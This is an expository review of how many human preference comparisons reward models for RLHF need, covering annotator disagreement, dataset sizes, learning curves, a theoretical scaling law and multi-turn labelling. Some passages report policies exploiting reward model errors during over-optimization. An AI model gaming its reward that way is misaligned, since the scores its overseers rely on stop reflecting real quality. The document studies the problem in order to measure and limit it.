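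When one of three annotators disagrees about a pair, the votes alone cannot show whether that person misread the text or holds a different standard, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out in a study of hate-speech labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving annotators some items again in a later session, with different wording or in a different order. Someone who keeps giving the same answer probably has a real preference, and the developer should keep that label even if it is in the minority, while someone whose answers change at random may have no preference to record. These checks cannot detect when annotators consistently interpret a question in different ways, as when one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting".

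When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The averages shifted by 13 points out of 100, much more than removing purely random noise should have caused. Another approach, described in *NUTMEG* (2025), is a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is while allowing different groups to have different correct answers. It requires data on which group each annotator belongs to, and many public datasets do not include even an identifier for each person.

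### Why better models make labels less informative

As the policy improves and its replies differ in subtler ways, the choice between them becomes harder to make and to predict. For *Llama 2*, Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen reply was, and tested its reward models separately on each answer:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen reply | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
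|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

On near-ties, both models did little better than guessing. Meta's annotators also agreed with each other less on these pairs, so the labels account for some of the errors. If an annotator were right only 54.7% of the time, each label would carry about 0.006 bits of information, compared with 0.29 at 80.7%. It would then take more than forty near-ties to provide as much information as one clear comparison. Reward model accuracy doesn't directly measure how often annotators are right, so the true ratio could be quite different.

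As the model Meta was training improved, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. This may be partly because Meta had asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

In the summary project, the same judges agreed less often when the summaries were more alike. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from an early model and the other from a person, but about 65% of the time when both came from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. By the formula, that drop cuts the information in a label from 0.49 bits to 0.23. After discussing a comparison, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time, but a shared conclusion is closer to one careful label than to two independent ones.

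## How many comparisons published systems used

Published totals range from 5,000 comparisons for a model that continues stories in a cheerful style to 26 million for a general-purpose reward model. The units differ between projects, so a larger total does not always mean more human work.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web and show evidence for its answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected to go with the HelpSteer2 ratings and released in October 2024. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on votes from a public forum.

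| System | Comparisons | Who labelled | Average turns | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story styles, 2019 | 5,000 per style | Scale AI workers | 1 | Choices of the best of four texts |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries, 2019 | 60,000 per kind of text | Scale AI workers | 1 | Choices of the best of four texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 1 | Choices between two summaries |
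| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 | About 40 contractors | — | Prompts, each with a ranking of 4–9 replies |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Helpfulness: 44,000 + 52,000 + 22,000. Harmlessness: 42,000 + 2,000 | Crowdworkers from MTurk and Upwork | 3.0 | Choices at each turn, without the weakest preferences |
| Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow, 2022 | 73,273 | British crowdworkers with degrees | — | Choices among 2–5 replies, some from an older project |
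| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1,418,091 | Meta's annotators | 3.9 | Choices between two replies |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Percentages only | Meta's annotators | 3.8 | Choices at each turn, some with an edited third reply |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | 7,118 | Scale AI annotators | 2.8 | Pairs left after filtering, usually with 3–5 judgements each |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | 40,476 | More than 6,400 annotators | 3.5 | Pairs with 3–5 judgements each, including ties |
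| Wang and colleagues, WorldPM, 2025 | About 15 million | Forum users | 1 | Pairs of answers with different vote totals |
| Liu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 26 million | Mostly AI models | — | Curated pairs, fewer than 500,000 of them fully checked by people |

The average for Anthropic's assistant comes from Meta, which reused the data for Llama 2. NVIDIA's averages are for the conversation shown before each pair of replies, and NVIDIA may have counted turns differently from Meta.

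### What each total counts

InstructGPT's total counts 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine replies, so the rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI used about a fifth as much data as Anthropic did for its assistant if each prompt counts once, but it may have used seven times as much if every pair counts. Counting only pairs of neighbours in each ranking, which determine all the other pairs, gives 100,000 to 266,000, a similar scale to Anthropic's data.

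Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and counted each choice as one label. Each choice shows that one text beats the other three, but not how those three rank. It can carry up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a choice between two texts. The totals also include repeated labels, because the researchers gave 5% of the questions to five people each to measure agreement. The 60,000 labels for each kind of summary therefore cover about 50,000 different questions.

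For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had annotators choose the best of two to five replies, then paired the winner with each loser. Their wording suggests that the 73,273 comparisons they report are choices, which would produce about 145,000 pairs. Almost a third of the choices came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations. In some of the others, annotators picked the best next message for the user, because the model wrote both sides of the conversation.

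Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons from about 40,000 conversations, or roughly four per conversation. Comparisons from one conversation share an annotator, a topic and much of their text, so they are less varied than the same number from separate prompts. NVIDIA asked annotators to judge only the last reply in each conversation, so the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* may cover about as many conversations as Anthropic's 162,000. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, so the developer has to reverse each choice before using it.

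The size of a filtered dataset can greatly understate how many judgements people made. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could call one reply slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both as invalid, but they could not call a tie. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, NVIDIA kept the three closest judgements for each pair and averaged them. It then removed 10% of the pairs because these three judgements were too far apart, and 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero, meaning no preference. That left 7,118 pairs, which implies about 10,100 at the start. At three to five judgements each, annotators made roughly 30,000 to 50,000 judgements, or between four and seven for every pair in the final dataset.

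The same filtering explains the very high agreement in NVIDIA's datasets. Weighted kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 afterwards. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference also reflects filtering. That dataset's 40,476 pairs include ties, which NVIDIA left out when training its reward models, so it trained them on fewer pairs.

A project's total depends on whether it includes reused data. Besides its own comparisons, Meta had about 1.5 million from public datasets for Llama 2, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Counts of the same public dataset can also differ. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons from OpenAI's summary project, whereas Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832. Meta probably included the comparisons that OpenAI had used to evaluate its models, which OpenAI also released.

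Wang and colleagues built WorldPM's 15 million pairs from StackExchange votes, without paying for comparisons. They took two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. Voters may not have read both answers, and an answer posted early has longer to collect votes. The source of the votes made a large difference. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, reward models trained on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora scored 84.4%, 77.0% and 69.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

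AI models supplied most of the labels in Skywork-Reward-V2, and people fully checked fewer than 2% of the 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues report a weekly annotator output that adds up to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels over nine months. So although Skywork-Reward-V2 has the largest total in the table, it may have taken less human work than Anthropic's project.

### How reliable the results were

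Two OpenAI projects collected nearly the same number of comparisons of summaries and got very different results. In one, by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Annotators had instructions to penalise mistakes but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. The reward model had learned the annotators' preferences, which differed from the researchers'. On four-way choices between summaries, the two groups agreed only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

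A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised their annotators more closely. Annotators preferred the new model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length. This figure is lower than 96% but reflects a better system, because the annotators' choices now matched the researchers' judgement much more closely. On news articles, which the reward model had not trained on, it agreed with annotators on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%). It was still biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

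The teams behind general assistants used broader tests. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred their model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Their reward model ranked the better answer higher in 86% of test pairs on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its worst mistakes were on honesty, where in three cases it confidently ranked a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

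Annotators judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. People who deliberately tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow did worse on some rules, such as those against stereotypes and medical advice, which Glaese and colleagues suggest was partly due to a shortage of training data. The training data for the rules came from a further 14,576 conversations, which are not included in the total of 73,273 comparisons.

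Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 had access to far more commissioned comparisons than any of these, yet it picked the human-preferred reply in only 63.2% of pairs in Meta's own helpfulness test. The pairs were hard because both replies came from versions of Llama 2 and Meta kept the near-ties, on which the model did little better than guessing. GPT-4, which had not trained on Meta's data, scored 58.6% on the same pairs. Meta's model did much better on comparisons collected by others, scoring 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0% on Stanford's dataset of forum posts. Part of the difference may be that Meta's training mixture included public data.

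At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues reached 94.1% on RewardBench with the 7,118 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, the best result among more than 140 reward models in October 2024. The score is not comparable with Meta's 63.2%, because RewardBench is an easier test. Each of its 2,985 items pairs a reply that the benchmark's makers consider better with one they consider worse, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Few of these pairs resemble two similar replies from the same chatbot.

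The results from the small dataset also depended on other training data. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on an undisclosed number of its own comparisons. The model scored 84.0% on RewardBench before NVIDIA trained it further. Training on the new comparisons alone raised the score to between 91.5% and 92.7%, depending on the loss function. The best version also used the HelpSteer2 ratings. Training an untuned model on 7,000 pairs would probably achieve less.

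The choice of data mattered. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Llama-3-70B models trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset scored no more than 60% on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Two likely reasons are HelpSteer2's careful labelling and the age of Anthropic's data, which compares replies from much weaker models. A chatbot trained with NVIDIA's reward model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test in which an AI model judges the replies, and ranked first at the time.

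By 2025, leading reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to measure further progress. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also describes accidental clues in the test. In some maths questions, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently, so a model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. On RM-Bench, a harder replacement, the best earlier model scored 70.1%, and a model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4%. That model also started from a chatbot that Meta had already tuned.

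### Ranges for different purposes

Published systems for narrow tasks used from 5,000 comparisons for a simple writing style to about 65,000 for summaries. On the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got similar results with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, but worse results with fewer than 5,000. Summaries took far more effort. Annotators spent thousands of hours on OpenAI's 2020 training set, which implies an average of at least nearly two minutes per comparison.

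General assistants have used from 33,000 rankings (InstructGPT) to 1.4 million choices (Llama 2), with Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant in between. At $20 an hour, wages for labeling Llama 2's comparisons would be about $450,000 if each choice took 57 seconds, or $3.3 million if each took 419 seconds, plus the cost of writing the prompts. The assistants also differed in size, purpose and quality, so these totals do not show that Llama 2 needed all of its comparisons.

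Leading general-purpose reward models have used 7,000 to 40,000 carefully filtered human comparisons to further train models that had already been through preference training. Several people judged each pair, so this amounts to roughly 30,000 to 200,000 individual judgements. Skywork-Reward-V2 instead used up to 500,000 pairs checked by people and many millions labelled by AI models. Forum votes have so far supplemented other preference data. Adding more of them did not improve WorldPM on tests of subjective preference, and Wang and colleagues also trained it on datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 preference pairs afterwards.

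Each total was enough for the results its team reported, but a smaller one might have been enough too. Totals are scarcest for the most capable assistants because leading companies no longer publish them. For Llama 3, Meta disclosed that 82% of its comparisons were in general English and 7% were about programming, but not how many there were. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025.

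## How reward models improve as comparisons are added

To measure how much additional comparisons improve a reward model, researchers train the same model on larger and larger portions of a dataset and plot its accuracy. This plot, called a learning curve, can show how much accuracy changed with the last ten thousand comparisons, whereas a published total shows only how many comparisons a team bought.

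### Early learning curves

In the curves published between 2020 and 2023, reward models improve by a roughly constant amount each time the number of comparisons doubles. For OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

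Two years later, Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern at Anthropic with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They summarised it in a formula,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds about one point, almost the same as in the summary project. The trend was steadier when they trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone than on a mixture of the two. On OpenAI's summary data, their own models followed a more complicated pattern.

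In *Llama 2*, Meta's engineers retrained reward models of several sizes as each weekly batch of comparisons arrived. Accuracy was still rising when they stopped, after collecting 1.4 million comparisons.

These models are now several generations old, so the shape of the curves is a better guide than the exact numbers. More recently, *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, reports that accuracy rose with the number of pairs and with model size between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

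### What a log-linear curve means for a budget

This kind of curve is called log-linear because accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data is a straight line. Each further gain of the same size takes twice as many new comparisons as the one before. The table extends the summary project's slope beyond the 64,000 comparisons it was measured on, and calculates costs from the earlier wage estimates of 32 cents for a quick comparison and $2.33 for a slow one.

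| Total comparisons | Accuracy gained since 64,000 | Extra wages, quick comparisons | Extra wages, slow comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1.1 points | $20,000 | $149,000 |
| 256,000 | 2.2 points | $61,000 | $447,000 |
| 512,000 | 3.3 points | $143,000 | $1.04 million |
| 1,024,000 | 4.4 points | $307,000 | $2.24 million |

When pairs are chosen at random, each further point of accuracy takes more comparisons than the last. Developers can try to improve the reward model with fewer comparisons by choosing which pairs to label.

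The line must also eventually flatten, because no reward model can predict annotators' mistakes. Bai and colleagues' formula gives a model with 100 billion parameters 72% accuracy at 80,000 comparisons. If Anthropic's annotators picked the better reply 75.5% of the time, as estimated earlier, the line would reach that limit at about 820,000 comparisons. The 75.5% figure is rough, so the real limit may be higher.

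Raising a reward model's average accuracy by a point may also do little for the policy if the gain comes from pairs of replies that are nearly equal in quality. Meta's engineers argued that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the policy.

### How more data delays over-optimization

Extra comparisons also let the policy move further from its starting point before over-optimization makes its replies worse.

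Gao and colleagues trained reward models on up to 90,000 labels from a simulated annotator. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and policies trained against them improved little. Above that number, all the reward models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer labels to start improving, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

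Four passes through the same set of labels gave the same true quality as one pass, while a single pass through four times as many labels gave much better results.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well when a policy is optimized against them, even if one has more parameters and the other had more data. If so, a developer can partly make up for a shortage of labels by paying for a larger reward model. This fits the summary project's slopes, which show a larger gain from doubling the model than from doubling the data.

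Bai and colleagues checked whether a policy trained on a reward model's scores had really improved, without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on the first model's scores and also scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

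These findings don't give a formula for how much data a policy needs. Gao and colleagues could describe how their curves changed with reward model size, but they found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons.

### The square-root-of-log law

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a rule in September 2026. They started from a simplified model with a large stock of possible replies, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M comparisons without knowing which replies are good or which prompt will come up.

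The starting policy knows nothing about quality, so its replies are average. The trained policy can use the comparisons but has to stay within a divergence budget K. Its average gain in quality over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where log is the natural logarithm. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit.

The proof derives the two limits separately. To raise average quality, the policy has to shift probability towards better replies, which increases divergence. A standard inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

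The other limit depends on how many replies were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which 2pM on average are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy always finds the highest-quality reply among the relevant ones compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Replacing N with 1 + 2pM gives the second limit, where the extra 1 covers the option of choosing none of the compared replies.

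The limit rises slowly because excellent replies are so rare in a normal distribution that each further improvement requires many times more candidates.

Suppose K is large enough not to matter, and a developer goes from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000:

| Share of replies relevant to a prompt | Limit at 30,000 | Limit at 300,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4.69σ | 5.16σ | 10% |
| p = 0.001 | 2.87σ | 3.58σ | 25% |

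The extra 270,000 comparisons would cost about $86,000 in wages if they were quick and $629,000 if they were slow. The percentage gain is larger when p is small because the developer starts with few relevant replies.

The divergence budget K must be at least 13.3 for the full increase in the first row and 6.4 for the second. Picking the best of 1,000 replies uses only 5.9 units, which caps the gain at 3.44σ. In the first row, that cap already applies at 30,000 comparisons, so ten times as many would not raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence budget in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

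They also proved that a developer can come close to the limit by taking about √(2M) replies and comparing every pair once, which ranks them all. For large datasets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Random errors in the labels change the constants but not the shape. However, the guarantee applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001, this requires at least eight million comparisons, so the real gain in the table's second row could be far below the limit.

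### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a simulated annotator. They took 1,000 prompts that real users had typed into a public chatbot site and generated 600 replies to each with a small Qwen model. Pairing the replies gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of this data as small as 600 comparisons.

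For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then picked the best reply from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest true quality each reward model achieved, as judged by the simulated annotator. They fitted several formulas to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation each formula explains.

With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, the results were:

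| Formula fitted to the gain | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The test clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It hardly separates log M from √(log M), because over this range √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fitted slightly but significantly better. When the researchers added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M did marginally better for the smallest model. The choice between them hardly matters for budgeting, since both formulas predict small gains from large increases in data.

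The theory is also less closely tied to the experiment than the good fit suggests. In the theory, comparisons give no information about replies that nobody compared. In the test, the reward models judged only new replies, and they succeeded only because they had learned patterns that carry over between replies. The number p stands in for this carry-over, but Aouad and colleagues do not estimate it, so the law predicts the shape of the curve but not its height.

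The design of the test may also have affected the curve, because the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and a dataset of 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts might have done much better. The researchers leave tests with human labels and with full policy training to future work.

### Precision and coverage

An older theoretical result seems to promise faster progress. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that the true score of a reply is a weighted sum of d known features. A feature could be any number that describes the reply, such as its length. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the error in the estimated weights after n comparisons is at most about

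C√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons halve the error.

This is consistent with the square-root-of-log law. The error in the weights can keep shrinking at a steady rate while the policy improves more and more slowly, because scoring replies more precisely does not make excellent ones more common.

The formula also measures error only on the kinds of comparisons in the training data. Suppose every training pair contains two replies of equal length. The comparisons cannot show whether people prefer short replies, and a million more of the same kind would not help. If the policy starts writing very long replies, the reward model's scores for them are guesses.

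A reply that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance, and a policy that always chooses the highest estimated score will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible replies and proved that such a policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

Their remedy is to judge each policy pessimistically, by the lowest score consistent with the data. The chosen policy's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's replies poorly. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. This supports both collecting on-policy data and penalising divergence, since each helps keep the policy's replies within what the comparisons cover.

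The proofs assume fixed features, but developers usually retrain the whole reward model, so they cannot use the formula to work out how many comparisons to buy.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Results from Alibaba appear to show that more preference data sometimes does nothing. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers. They tracked the loss on other test sets, which falls as predictions improve:

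| Kind of test | What happened as forum data increased |
|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors and answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell at every model size |
| Objective: mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions | Loss fell consistently only for the 72-billion-parameter model |
| Subjective: choices by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

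The objective results suggest that more data may not help a small model on hard questions. *AceMath* (2024) reports the same pattern in reward models for mathematics. On school-level problems, models of every size improved with more data. On harder tests, including college-level ones, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing, while those of 14 and 32 billion improved.

The subjective results need not contradict the early learning curves, because the tests were different. Stiennon, Bai and Meta's engineers tested their reward models on choices from the same pool of annotators who supplied the training data. WorldPM was trained on forum votes, but the subjective tests used choices by other people or by GPT-4. WorldPM's accuracy on held-out forum votes rose with more data.

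Wang and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to length. Early in training, WorldPM predicted the votes correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. The 57% figure then rose steadily while the 82% figure stayed about the same, so the model was relying less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted replies, so a model that stops favouring them can get worse at predicting those choices. After adjusting for length and formatting, the largest model scored better than the 7-billion-parameter one in most of these tests. But adding data still didn't improve the results, and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

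A second apparent conflict comes from Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), who concluded in *Does RLHF Scale?* that RLHF benefits much less from extra data and computing than the first stage of training does. Only one of the two kinds of data in their experiments involved labels.

In one experiment, reward models trained on solutions to 11,000 maths problems, each marked as correct or incorrect, got better at picking good solutions as the data grew. New problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. With about 55,000 solutions, for example, five solutions to every problem worked better than 40 solutions to an eighth of them. If the same is true of preferences, a developer should spread a fixed number of comparisons over many prompts.

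The other experiment kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more prompts, over 200,000 in all. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on maths and programming tests improved early and then levelled off. The added prompts came with no new labels, so M stayed the same while the policy moved further from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues' law would predict a plateau under these conditions.

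Hou and colleagues' results give reason to question the expectation of Meta's engineers that any improvement in the reward model would carry over directly to the policy. Using the reward model to choose the best of several replies raised test results much more than training the policy on its scores did. Training also helped larger policies less. With the same reward model, it added 4.4 points on reasoning tests for a policy with 9 billion parameters but only 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

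### Size against composition

The number of pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to its usefulness unless we also know what the pairs contain. Before adding any forum data, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of three public datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs; UltraFeedback, which an AI model labelled, with about 100,000; and RLHFlow, with about 800,000. The scores below are accuracies adjusted for length and formatting.

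| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by chatbot users | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Mathematics | 71.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
| Hard chat questions | 81.3% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Harmlessness | 72.7% | 69.7% | 62.9% |

The largest dataset was clearly the best for mathematics but the worst for harmlessness. On hard chat questions, it did no better than a dataset about a hundredth of its size. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case with Skywork-Reward-V2, where adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

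Shen and colleagues measured learning curves for four public datasets, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. When the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, accuracy rose with the amount of training data, but at varying rates. It rose fastest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling of the data added 2.4% to 4.7% on average. The largest models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones, perhaps because their accuracy started closer to the maximum.

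On RewardBench, however, more data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. Regardless of dataset size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, Anthropic's data for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset, presumably on safety.

They also looked for a simple way to predict how useful a pair is for training. They used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to select pairs with clearly different replies, then compared these with a random sample of the same size. The selected pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more, so contrast between replies is not a reliable sign of a useful pair, at least for larger models.

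### Why no single number is enough

A reward model can need very different amounts of data depending on how its choices are judged. Wang and colleagues had the largest WorldPM model pick the best of 256 replies and scored its choices on two tests with AI judges. On Alpaca Eval, its choices were best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, they kept improving until about 10 million.

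The right number of comparisons also depends on how strongly the developer intends to optimize the policy. Under Aouad and colleagues' law with p = 0.001, more labels stop raising the limit at about 2,600 comparisons if the developer picks the best of 16 replies, and at about 184,000 if the developer picks the best of 1,000.

The number of comparisons a reward model needs also depends on its earlier training. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, it scored 70.5% on a programming test, or 78.8% if it had first trained on forum votes. With RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs, training on forum votes first raised the score only from 82.3% to 82.4%. A minimum such as Gao and colleagues' 2,000 labels therefore applies only to models like the ones they tested.

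A developer can still measure the curve for its own project after the first few batches, by training on a quarter, a half and all of the labels so far. If going from half to all of them added one point, doubling the labels again will probably add about one more, at twice the price of the last doubling. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report a similar comparison, between training on all of it and on just 10% to 25%.

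Doubling the number of training comparisons usually improves accuracy only slightly, so detecting the gain requires a large test set. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. At 70% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the typical gain from doubling. With 10,000 test comparisons, the error falls to about half a point. Testing both reward models on the same pairs further reduces the error in the difference between them. Even so, a small project may have to set aside a substantial share of its labels to find out whether buying more is worthwhile.

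## Why longer conversations take more work to label

To choose between two replies in the middle of a conversation, an annotator has to know what came before. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert recipe in the fifth, a recipe for almond cake is dangerous, but only an annotator who has read the first message can notice. Early chat models often made mistakes of this kind. Meta's engineers gave a version of Llama 2 a fact, such as a hobby, in the first message and asked about it later. According to *Llama 2*, the model remembered the fact every time at the second turn, 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth, and an extra training step fixed the problem.

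### Collecting comparisons turn by turn

Anthropic's annotators chose between two replies at every turn, indicated how strong their preference was, and continued the conversation from the reply they chose. The two replies could come from the same model or from two different ones. Each choice produced one training example, containing the conversation so far and both replies. A four-turn conversation therefore produces up to four examples, and the last one repeats most of the text in the first three.

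Meta's examples also include any earlier conversation. Meta took the two replies from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of each version's output so that the replies would differ more.

Annotators also have to wait for replies at every turn. For part of the project, Anthropic's system usually generated 16 replies for each one it showed and used a reward model to pick the best. Annotators told Bai and colleagues that this slowed conversations, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

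### How one turn affects the next

Examples from the same conversation are not independent. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a conversation produces m examples and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, four turns are worth 2.5 independent examples and ten turns are worth 3.6. The last six turns add only 1.1. Long conversations can still be worth collecting, because a reward model that has to score replies at the tenth turn needs to train on some. But a developer who only wants varied examples gets more from starting new conversations. The developer also has to keep each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the reward model will have trained on much of the text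 it is tested on.

The annotator's earlier choices also determine what later replies respond to. By the fourth turn of a helpfulness conversation, the annotator has chosen the better of two replies three times. Picking one reply from each pair at random would give the same three replies only one time in eight. The conversations in the training data therefore tend to go better than those the model will have with real users, where nobody removes the weaker reply.

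When an annotator makes a bad choice, the mistake stays in the conversation. Bai and colleagues did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred replies with broken web addresses. Later replies had to build on the false information. Even a choice that was too uncertain to train on could affect every later example from the same conversation, because the conversation still continued from one of the two replies.

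In the harmlessness data, annotators continued from the *more harmful* reply, so these conversations got worse as they went on. This let annotators explore bad behaviour thoroughly, which helped Anthropic's other research. But Bai and colleagues believed this approach made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue mainly from the better reply. One likely reason is that the data contained few conversations in which the model recovered from a bad start.

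The annotator who chooses a reply also wrote the message it answers. This makes the choice easier, because the annotator knows what they wanted. Someone who reads the conversation later has to guess, which may partly explain why Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs.

But it also means the same people write the questions and judge the answers. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 of their workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site had produced roughly 80% of the data. A reward model trained on such data learns what these people like, mostly on subjects they chose.

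### How much there is to read

*Llama 2* reports an average of about 31 tokens for a user's message and 234 for a reply. At each turn, the annotator holding the conversation deals with one message and two replies, or about 500 tokens. This annotator already knows the earlier turns, so the reading load for a conversation of n turns is about 500n tokens.

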